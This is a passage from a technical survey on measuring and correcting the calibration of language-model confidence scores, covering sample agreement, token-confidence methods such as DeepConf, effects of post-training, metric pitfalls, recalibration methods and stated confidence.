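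The main drawback of sample agreement is the computation it takes. The reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 1,373 tokens of reasoning per MathVista question, so ten samples take nearly 14,000 tokens. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. With fewer samples, the score has fewer possible values, so more answers tie. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the average AUROC of sample agreement on maths tasks rose from 0.706 with the smallest number of samples to 0.794 with the largest. Combining sample agreement with stated confidence gave 0.842 even with the smallest number, so adding a second kind of score may improve AUROC with less computation than drawing more samples.

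The agreement figure has to be for the same answer that the evaluator grades. Welch and colleagues graded the most common answer. If a deployed system shows the answer from a single trace, the confidence it reports should be the share of samples that match that answer. In the example, a user who sees B should see a confidence of 0.40.

P(True) is an alternative when ten samples would take too much compute, because it needs only one further query. Its results after reasoning were mixed. On MathVista, its rejection ratio rose from 0.473 to 0.557 with prompted reasoning but was only 0.291 in the reasoning-trained model.

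### Confidence from the trace's own tokens

The reasoning tokens also have probabilities, and the model may hesitate there even if it doesn't hesitate over the final answer. DeepConf, the best-known method of this kind, takes the $k$ most likely tokens at each position and computes

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_t^{(j)}$$

where $p_t^{(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. The minus sign makes the formula look backwards, but the score is high when the model is sure. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31, while 0.50 and 0.40 give 0.80, because a confident model leaves very little probability for the runner-up. DeepConf averages this value over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest window. It then drops low-scoring traces before a majority vote, or stops them early to save computation.

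Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, argues that this score mostly measures how long the trace is. Mallappa sampled 16 traces for each of 500 maths problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, then calculated AUROC within each problem by comparing its right and wrong traces.

| Score for a trace | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
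| Length, with shorter traces ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Counting tokens did as well as DeepConf on GSM8K and better on MATH500, a set of competition problems. DeepConf's score was no better than chance once the effect of length was removed.

Part of the explanation is that a longer trace has more windows, and so more chances for one of them to have low confidence. Token confidence drifts slowly, so it can stay low for a whole window. If it varied independently from token to token, averaging over the window would smooth out the dips. When Mallappa extended the scored part of the same MATH500 traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of the lowest window fell by 0.74. Shuffling the tokens within each trace, which removes the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15.

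The objection is convincing for this model, but it may not hold for the larger models and harder problems on which DeepConf reported its gains. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong traces. Comparing traces within a problem also removes differences in difficulty between problems, which is sensible for choosing among traces but not for deciding which questions to decline. A score that is low on hard questions can still be useful for abstention, even if it works by tracking trace length. In that case, the evaluator should report length as a baseline, since it needs no log-probabilities or extra computation.

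Later methods use more of the trace's shape. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that average token confidence can point the wrong way on hard problems. On coding problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved less than 20% of the time, wrong outputs had a higher average (9.03) than right ones (8.79). Their score rewards high confidence at the end of the reasoning and penalises it near the start, on the theory that a model that is sure too soon has not considered alternatives:

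$$S = C_{\text{final}} - \alpha\, C_{\text{initial}}$$

Both terms are averages over a fixed number of tokens, so a longer trace has no extra chances of a low value. One version leaves out the final answer's tokens, because Kong and colleagues consider their probabilities artificially high whatever the quality of the reasoning. Choosing the output with the highest score raised accuracy on the full set of coding problems from 65.7% to 69.7%.

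*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) trained a small network to predict correctness from up to the last 2,048 confidence values of a trace. The network separated right traces from wrong ones better than a plain average over the end of the trace, and the most useful values were generally near the end. Training it requires labelled traces, and the training set had 128 for each of 600 questions. Most of the experiments used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Mallappa's, so length is the first alternative explanation to rule out.

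DeepConf's score and Kong and colleagues' score are not probabilities, so they must be converted to probabilities using labelled answers before they can be used to calculate an ECE or a Brier score.

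## Testing and correcting the calibration of the score

An answer's likelihood lies between 0 and 1, but it may not match the chance that the answer is right. Pretraining gives some reason to expect a match, but post-training often removes that reason, so an evaluator has to test the score on labelled answers and usually correct it.

### Why pretraining might produce calibrated answers

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text. Training reduces its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. Suppose the next token after a certain kind of context is "Paris" 60% of the time, and the model gives "Paris" probability $q$. Treating all other tokens as a single alternative, the expected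 loss is

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

If a model's answers are right 60% of the time and it gives each one a confidence of $q$, its expected log loss is $-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$. This is 0.696 when $q$ is 0.7 and 0.673 when $q$ is 0.6, so an overconfident model can reduce its loss by becoming less confident.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the argument from tokens to whole answers. It groups a model's possible outputs by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and treats the total probability of the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering the probability of every output in the largest group would reduce its loss. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

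The proof doesn't show that real models reach this point. To argue that they do, the paper assumes that pretraining finds any improvement the model could easily learn. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing its first token, how likely it is to end up giving each answer. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less so for a maths problem that takes several written steps.

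The paper tested these predictions in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and response style. It measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled outputs that gave the most common answer. Base models that replied with a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. When base models reasoned before answering maths problems, they were poorly calibrated.

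In a further, more direct test of the explanation, a small add-on to each of several Qwen2.5 base models was trained to predict, from the question alone, how that model's answers would be distributed. Models and response styles for which this prediction was easy were also better calibrated. This is the result expected if the explanation is right, but it is only a correlation, from one model family on one set of maths problems.

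### Why the likelihood can still be miscalibrated

These results are for sample agreement, so they apply only partly to the likelihood of one answer. They apply most closely to multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer. In free text, the argument applies to the total probability of all wordings of an answer, so the likelihood of a single wording can still be too low. The argument gives no reason to expect the length-normalised likelihood to be calibrated, because that score isn't the probability of any output.

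Log loss also rewards predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If 70% of the texts that answer a question are right and 30% repeat a misconception, the loss is lowest when the model gives those answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Across a set of questions with this 70/30 split, the model's most likely answer would always have 70% confidence, but its accuracy would be 100% if the majority were always right and 0% if the majority always repeated the misconception.

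Low loss over all the training text doesn't guarantee calibration on a particular benchmark. A model could be overconfident about medicine and underconfident about geography, with the errors canceling out on average. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* therefore has to assume that the model's loss is also close to optimal on each benchmark.

### How post-training changes answer probabilities

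Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same log loss on example replies. Later stages have different objectives. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the preferred reply in each pair.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that these later objectives push probabilities toward 0 and 1. To see why, suppose, as in the earlier example, that answer A is right on 60% of similar questions and B on the rest. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a model that gives A with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$. This reward is highest when $q$ is 1, whereas log loss is lowest when $q$ is 0.6.

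Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, give a related explanation of how preference training makes models overconfident. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, the trained model may favour it far more than 70% of the time. They suggest that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is right.

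Xiao and colleagues trace the first observation of the problem to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, whose calibration worsened after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Later studies of open models let us compare individual training stages. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the option-letter confidence of three post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

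| Post-training of Llama-3.1-8B | ECE |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 25.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 25.2% |

Most of the increase came with DPO, and the final stage of reinforcement learning added almost nothing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found a similar pattern in three models based on Mistral-7B: the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the base model or the version with only supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning may also worsen calibration. On MedMCQA, the base version of the closely related Llama-3-8B had an ECE of 9.5%, well below the 14.9% in the first row.

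Xie and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data. For four classification tasks, the confidence score was the probability of a label, normalised over the candidate labels. For three tasks with free-text answers, it was P(True), normalised over the tokens "Yes" and "No".

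| Further training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both reduced ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although Xie and colleagues conclude that both methods made confidence less reliable. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model stays just as confident. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much harm that first round did. Supervised fine-tuning repaired calibration far better than GRPO or DPO, but the training data came from the same seven tasks as the test, so the improvement could be smaller on other tasks.

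The damage also varies a lot between models. On the four classification tasks, without further training, GLM-4-9B's ECE was between 0.016 and 0.086, while Gemma-3-4B's was between 0.154 and 0.357. Xiao and colleagues found that Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B was fairly well calibrated, and chose four other models for their experiments because they were poorly calibrated. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a post-trained model is badly calibrated, or assume how large its calibration error is.

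### Testing the score

A reliability diagram is the best place to start. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. In the ten-answer example from the first section, the model is overconfident in both groups, with an accuracy of 0.6 at confidence 0.9 and 0.4 at confidence 0.5. Some authors, including Xie and colleagues, swap the axes, so overconfident bins appear above the diagonal in their diagrams.

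The diagram should also show how many answers are in each bin, because a point far from the diagonal is weak evidence of miscalibration if it represents only five answers.

ECE reduces the diagram to one number, which can be too low or too high depending on the bins. In a wide bin, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose half the answers in a bin have confidence 0.82 and accuracy 0.70, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and accuracy 1.00. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so its gap is zero, although each half is off by 0.12.

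Narrow bins make calibration look worse than it is, because chance alone makes accuracy differ from confidence when a bin has few answers. For a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8, the expected gap is about 0.10 in a bin of ten answers and 0.01 in a bin of 1,000. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps, so these chance errors don't cancel, and small test sets inflate it.

The choice of estimator for calibration error may matter less than other decisions. Kim and Kang replaced ten-bin ECE with three estimators that don't use fixed bins. Each changed the difference in calibration error between stated and token confidence by 0.027 or less on average, though the largest change for a single combination of model and dataset was 0.092. Using 5 to 50 bins didn't change how often the scoring context reversed which kind of confidence was better calibrated. The choice of estimator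 could matter more with only a few hundred answers per setting.

A ranking metric such as AUROC should accompany ECE, because a useless score can have a low ECE. In an extreme example, Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, and it moved toward guessing at random among four options, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

Comparing two scores also requires an estimate of how much the difference could change with another sample of questions. A paired bootstrap provides one:

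```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw n questions at random, with replacement
    d = ECE(score A on these questions) - ECE(score B on these questions)
    save d

interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the saved differences
```

Both scores use the same questions in each draw, so an unusually hard draw affects both. If the 95% interval for the difference between the scores excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due only to the choice of questions. The same procedure works for AUROC. If the data include several answers to each question, the evaluator should draw questions and keep all the answers to each one together, because answers to the same question aren't independent.

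Kim and Kang compared scores after the bare question with scores after the generating prompt. The interval for the change in ECE excluded zero in 19 of 20 settings, and the interval for the change in AUROC excluded zero in 17. Kim and Kang didn't adjust for multiple comparisons. About one in 20 intervals would exclude zero by chance even if the context had no effect, so the overall pattern is much stronger evidence than the result in any single setting.

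### Scores close to 1 and tied scores

Post-trained models often give most of their answers scores close to 1. Suppose 1,000 answers all have scores above 0.9, with a mean of 0.98, and 80% are right. Ten equal-width bins put every answer in the last bin, so the reliability diagram has one point and the ECE is 0.18. The ECE correctly measures the average overconfidence, but neither it nor the diagram shows whether an answer scored 0.999 is more likely to be right than one scored 0.93.

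Bins with equal numbers of answers would show this. One could also plot the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which are 2.6 for 0.93 and 6.9 for 0.999.

Scores that cluster near 0 and 1 also make thresholds hard to use. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct look up documents whenever its confidence in an answer to a trivia question fell below a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that led to a lookup rose only from 25.0% to 30.6%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised it from 1.6% to 83.5%, so an operator could choose almost any trade-off between fewer lookups and higher accuracy.

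Tied scores cause a different problem. Many evaluations use an accuracy–rejection curve, which is like the curves behind the prediction rejection ratio but plots accuracy instead of the error rate. The area under the curve summarises how well the score ranks answers. If five answers have the same confidence, a threshold must reject all five or none, so the curve should stay flat until the system rejects the whole group. Some software instead draws a straight line to the next point, as if accuracy rose gradually.

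The ten-answer example shows how misleading this can be. By convention, accuracy is 1 once the system has rejected everything.

| Confidence assigned to the ten answers | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first five, 0.5 for the rest | 0.675 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 for all ten | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 for every right answer, 0.1 for every wrong one | 0.875 | 0.75 |

Using straight lines wrongly ranks a score that is the same for every answer above one that carries some information, while using steps ranks them correctly.

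Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found the same problem in real results when they compared five confidence scores from Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets (*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*). With straight lines, sample agreement had the largest area (0.808) and token probability the smallest (0.723). With steps, the area for sample agreement fell to 0.683, the lowest of the five, while token probability stayed at 0.723 and moved up to third. The agreement score came from only four samples, so it could take very few values.

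Token probabilities rarely tie unless rounded, so drawing straight lines across ties mostly makes the scores that token probabilities are compared with look better than they are. Kim and Kang avoid the problem by averaging over every possible order of the tied answers.

### How the correctness rule changes ECE

Every calibration metric compares confidence with a correctness label, so changing the rule that assigns the label can change the result even if the answers and scores stay the same. Kim and Kang's default rule accepts an answer if it matches a reference answer or if either contains the other, ignoring case and punctuation. Exact match also ignores case and punctuation but requires the two to be identical. On three datasets, switching to exact match lowered average accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7%. Kim and Kang left out TruthfulQA because exact match accepted fewer than 5% of the answers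 to its questions.

Switching the rule changed the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by an average of 0.181 when answers were scored after the bare question, but by 0.005 after the generating prompt. The 0.005 is a change in the difference between two ECEs, so it does not show that the token score's own ECE hardly depends on the rule after that prompt.

In a simplified example with similar numbers, stated confidence averages 0.85, and the token score averages 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the generating prompt. If a score is above accuracy in every bin, or below it in every bin, its ECE is the absolute difference between its mean and the overall accuracy.

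| Scoring context | Accuracy | ECE of token score | ECE of stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, default rule | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Bare question, exact match | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Generating prompt, default rule | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Generating prompt, exact match | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

When the token score is computed after the bare question, it is below accuracy. A stricter rule lowers accuracy, which brings it closer to the token score and further from stated confidence. When the token score is computed after the generating prompt, both scores are above accuracy, so a stricter rule raises the ECE of both by 0.10 and the difference between their ECEs stays the same.

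A strict grading rule that rejects correct answers can make an overconfident model look more overconfident and an underconfident one look better calibrated. Checking a sample of the labels by hand, especially high-confidence answers marked wrong, shows how much of the apparent overconfidence comes from the rule.

### Correcting the score with labelled answers

Recalibration converts each score into a better estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The evaluator fits the conversion on one set of labelled answers and tests it on another.

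Temperature scaling is the simplest method. It divides the logits of all the options by a number $\tau$, as in sampling with a temperature, but only after the model has chosen its answer. The evaluator picks the $\tau$ that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled answers. For example, if two options have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, a $\tau$ of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. The preferred option never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

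A length-normalised likelihood has no list of alternatives to rescale, so the evaluator can instead divide the score's log-odds by $\tau$ and convert the result back to a probability. This can't correct a score of 0.5, because its log-odds are zero and stay zero after the division.

Platt scaling adds a second number, so it can move the scores up or down as well as spread them out or pull them together. It fits a logistic curve to the score or, as here, to its log-odds:

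$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of the original score, and the evaluator chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise log loss.

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting set of steps that never go down as the score rises, without assuming a particular curve. If three equally large groups with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have accuracies of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, it merges the last two and gives both 0.55. This flexibility requires more labelled answers than fitting a fixed curve, and the merging creates ties.

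In the ten-answer example, the right correction changes 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.4.

| Correction | 0.9 becomes | 0.5 becomes | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Temperature scaling, $\tau$ = 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Platt scaling, $a$ = 0.37, $b$ = −0.41 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

AUROC stays at 0.60 because all three methods keep the answers in the same order. The ECE of zero isn't evidence that the correction works, because the method was fitted to the accuracy of the same answers it was tested on. The correction has to be tested on answers that weren't used to fit it. If labels are scarce, the evaluator can split the labeled answers into five parts and correct each part with a conversion fitted on the other four.

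Temperature scaling applied to a list of options can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, as the earlier example of sampling temperature showed. The evaluator should measure AUROC again after this correction.

Recalibrating a score can't add information that the score lacks. Kim and Kang fitted isotonic regression separately in each scoring context. Scores taken after the generating prompt, which ranked the answers better, still had a lower (better) Brier score than those taken after the bare question, 0.170 compared with 0.196.

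### Using the base model instead of labels

Labels can be expensive, particularly in fields such as medicine. Luo and colleagues avoid them by giving a base model and the post-trained model the same unlabelled questions, then finding the temperature that brings the post-trained model's option probabilities closest to the base model's.

Fitting the temperature to match the base model's probabilities on every question makes the post-trained model underconfident, because the two models sometimes give different answers. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, while the post-trained model gives B the higher probability. No temperature can bring the post-trained model's probability for B below 0.5, so the closest match comes from the highest possible temperature. The base model's low probability for B may also be a poor target if post-training corrected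 the model's answer. Luo and colleagues therefore use only the questions on which both models give the same answer.

The table shows the average ECE over the 57 subjects in MMLU.

| Model | No correction | Temperature fitted on labels | Temperature fitted to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23.7% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 16.2% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
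| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 12.9% | 8.4% | 7.8% |

The method did about as well as using labels, but Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject, so the labelled sets were small. With more labels, ordinary temperature scaling might have done better than the method.

The guide can be the base version of a different model. Using the base version of Gemma-3-12B, Luo and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0%. Two less well-calibrated base models gave slightly worse results. The method's main weakness is that it depends on the base model's calibration, which an evaluator can't check on the task without labels. The questions on which the models agree may also be easier than the rest, so a temperature that suits those questions may leave the post-trained model overconfident on the others.

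### When a correction stops working

A correction fitted in one scoring context can do serious harm in another. Kim and Kang fitted corrections to the scores from one of two contexts and applied them to the same answers' scores from the other. They measured how much higher the Brier score was than with a correction fitted in that second context.

| Context used for fitting | Context of the corrected scores | Increase with isotonic regression | Increase with Platt scaling |
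|---|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | Bare question | 0.124 | 0.128 |
| Bare question | Generating prompt | 0.149 | 0.049 |

The Brier score rose in all 20 settings, with both methods and in both directions. With isotonic regression, it rose to about 0.32 in either direction. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, so the wrong correction was worse than having no information about the answers.

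The scores' different levels explain much of this. A conversion fitted to scores taken after the generating prompt treats a score of 0.149 as a sign that the answer is almost certainly wrong, but 0.149 is the average score after the bare question. Platt scaling did less harm in the other direction, probably because scores after the bare question predict correctness so poorly that the fitted curve is nearly flat and gives most answers a similar, moderate confidence.

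Calibration can also be worse on new questions, even if the prompt stays the same. Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures on 3,000 questions from three multiple-choice datasets and tested them on other questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models on the same 3,000 questions to give the right letter, again using log loss.

| Model | ECE on familiar datasets: no correction | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ECE on ARC-Challenge: no correction | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
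|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Temperature scaling always helped on the familiar datasets. On ARC-Challenge, it worked well for Vicuna-7B but hardly at all for Olmo 2-7B. Fine-tuning carried over better than temperature scaling for two of the four models and about equally well for the other two. However, fine-tuning changes the model and some of its answers, so it is better suited to a developer who can retrain the system than to an evaluator who has to measure it as it is.

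## Asking the model to state its confidence

An evaluator can ask any model that returns text how sure it is, even without access to token probabilities. The stated number refers to the claim, so in principle it doesn't depend on how the answer is worded. Users who see "95% sure" may also act on it, so its calibration matters even if the token probabilities contain a better score.

### Ways of asking

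| Method | Sample prompt | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and probability together | "Give your best short answer and the probability (0 to 1) that it is correct." | The number after the answer |
| Probability in a second turn | Once the model has answered: "How likely is your answer to be correct? Reply with only a number from 0 to 100." | The number |
| Several guesses | "Give your three best guesses, each with the probability that it is correct." | The top guess and its probability |
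| Words instead of numbers | "Answer the question, then rate your confidence as low, medium or high." | A number assigned to the word |

Asking for the answer and the probability together takes only one query. Kim and Kang do this with a prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask the model for an option letter and a whole number from 0 to 100. Their prompt defines 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options.

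The model should state its confidence after its answer. A model writes from left to right, so a confidence stated first can reflect how hard the question looks, but not the text of an answer it hasn't written yet.

Asking for confidence in a second turn requires another query, but it lets the evaluator ask about any answer, including one from a person or another model. The evaluator can also ask about the same answer in different words. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 trivia questions and two models. Switching between equivalent prompts changed the stated confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. With a threshold of 0.8 for accepting an answer, the switch changed 4% to 9% of the decisions.

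Asking for several guesses is meant to make the model consider alternatives before it settles on a number. However, the probabilities it gives can total more than 1. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might give Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.2. If the total is below 1, the rest may belong to answers the model didn't list, so the evaluator shouldn't scale the numbers up to total 1.

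Another option is to ask several times and combine the results. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested a version that samples five answers with their stated confidences, and divides the total confidence in the chosen answer by the total for all five. If three samples say Canberra at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and two say Sydney at 0.7, Canberra gets 2.6 / 4.0 = 0.65. On TriviaQA, this raised AUROC for all three models tested, including from 0.516 to 0.685 for Mistral-7B. Calibration error (ECE) fell by less than two percentage points for two models and rose from 21.9% to 28.5% for Gemma-2-9B.

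### Choosing a scale

Seo and colleagues compared five scales, which they converted to numbers as follows.

| Scale | Possible replies | Numeric value |
|---|---|---|
| Letter grades | E, D, C, B, A | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Digits | 0 to 9 | The digit divided by 9 |
| Words | Low, medium, high | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Decimals | 0.0 to 1.0 | As written |
| Percentages | 0 to 100 | The percentage divided by 100 |

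When a model states its confidence as a letter or a word, the evaluator chooses the number each one stands for, and that choice affects the measured calibration. Counting "high" as 0.8 instead of 0.9 changes the ECE but not the AUROC.

Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 17.1% on TriviaQA when it stated its confidence in words and 26.9% when it stated a percentage. The limit on the word scale could explain most of this difference, because the highest answer, "high", counts as only 0.9. The model's accuracy was about 71% on the two scales for which Seo and colleagues report it. At that accuracy, a model that always said "high" would overstate its accuracy by 19 points, and one that always said "98%" would overstate it by 27.

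Coarse scales also produce more ties. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* trained Qwen3-8B to state its confidence on several scales. On maths benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.736 with three words, 0.790 with digits and 0.818 with decimals. Finer scales help only if the model uses the extra values, which models not trained to state their confidence often don't.

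Changing the scale can also cause parsing failures. When Kim and Kang asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and required the "Probability:" label, they kept only 26% of Llama-3-8B's outputs because the model often left out the label. They kept at least 99% of the outputs from every other model.

### P(True), between the two families

Like the methods above, P(True) involves asking the model a question, but the confidence comes from a token probability instead of a written number. A typical prompt contains the original question, the proposed answer "Canberra", and the text "Is the proposed answer correct? Reply True or False." If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.18, the confidence is 0.72, or 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80 after dividing by the total for the two words.

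Like a stated number, this score is about the claim, so the probability isn't split among alternative wordings of the answer. It also takes many more values than a written number, which avoids most ties, and the evaluator doesn't have to parse anything. However, it requires log-probabilities and has some of the faults of option letters. For example, the model may assign too much probability to "True" whatever the answer is. Also asking whether the answer is incorrect, and comparing the two results, would reveal such a bias.

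The prompt should also be consistent about who wrote the answer. Kim and Kang cite a finding from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that chat models are more confident in their own answer than in the same answer attributed to the user.

The same approach works with any scale whose values are single tokens. Suppose a model rates its confidence from 0 to 9, and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "9", 0.3 to "8" and 0.1 to "5". Greedy decoding outputs "9", which becomes a confidence of 1.0 when divided by 9. The probability-weighted average of the three ratings, divided by 9, is 0.92. This average would fall if a little probability moved from "9" to "5", but the greedy output would still be "9".

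### A stated number is generated text

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes stated confidence as a numeral that the model samples and a program then parses. The reported confidence therefore depends on the decoding method. For example, when choosing the number, the model might give "90" a probability of 0.5, "95" 0.3 and "60" 0.2. Greedy decoding will report 90%, but random sampling will report 60% in one run out of five.

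Stated confidence and the answer's likelihood can move in different directions. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured the two before and after a further message in a conversation. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the answer's likelihood rose while the stated confidence stayed the same or fell in 172 of 200 cases. The two measures also disagreed in other models, but in different patterns.

### When the model forms its confidence

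A model could compute its confidence only when asked for it, or it could already have assessed its answer by then. Kumaran and colleagues tested which happens by editing Gemma 3 27B's activations, the internal values it computes at each token and layer. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to choose a confidence level. The model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

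In one experiment, researchers copied the model's activation at the line break from a low-confidence question to the same position in a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, and copying at the next token had none. The model had therefore stored something related to its confidence before it was asked to state it.

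In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues used a shorter prompt and blocked information from reaching the position where the model writes the number. Blocking information from the question and answer changed about 10% of the replies, no more than a control did. Blocking information from the line break changed up to 21%. This suggests that the model mostly retrieves an earlier assessment instead of working one out from the question and answer. The effects were partial, and Kumaran and colleagues allow that other routes may contribute.

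They also tested whether the stated confidence simply repeats the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities, including the length-normalised one, together explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38.0%. The activation should predict better because it contains far more than six values. The 10.0% is more informative because it shows that most of the variation comes from something other than these measures.

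The variance figures are for Gemma 3 27B, but the line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how stated confidence relates to accuracy in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one linear formula to predict from a model's activations how often it will answer a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it will state. In Qwen2.5-7B, predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

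Each formula corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The directions for accuracy and stated confidence had a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Comparing single directions could miss a more complex relationship, so Miao and Ungar also compared a set of ten directions for accuracy with a set of ten for stated confidence. The angles between these sets were close to those between random sets.

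Changing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a direction associated with high stated confidence moved its average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% up to 86% or down to 18%. The model was only rating its confidence in these runs, so its stated confidence changed without any change in its ability to solve the problems.

Finally, they used the predicted accuracy to decide how far to move the stated confidence for each question. This reduced the ECE from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama and from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral-7B. The activations therefore contained information about accuracy that the stated confidence didn't reflect.

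Unlike Kumaran and colleagues, Miao and Ungar asked models how likely they were to solve a problem and told them not to solve it. Their results therefore describe confidence before answering, and confidence in a finished answer could be more closely related to accuracy.

### Numbers bunched near the top

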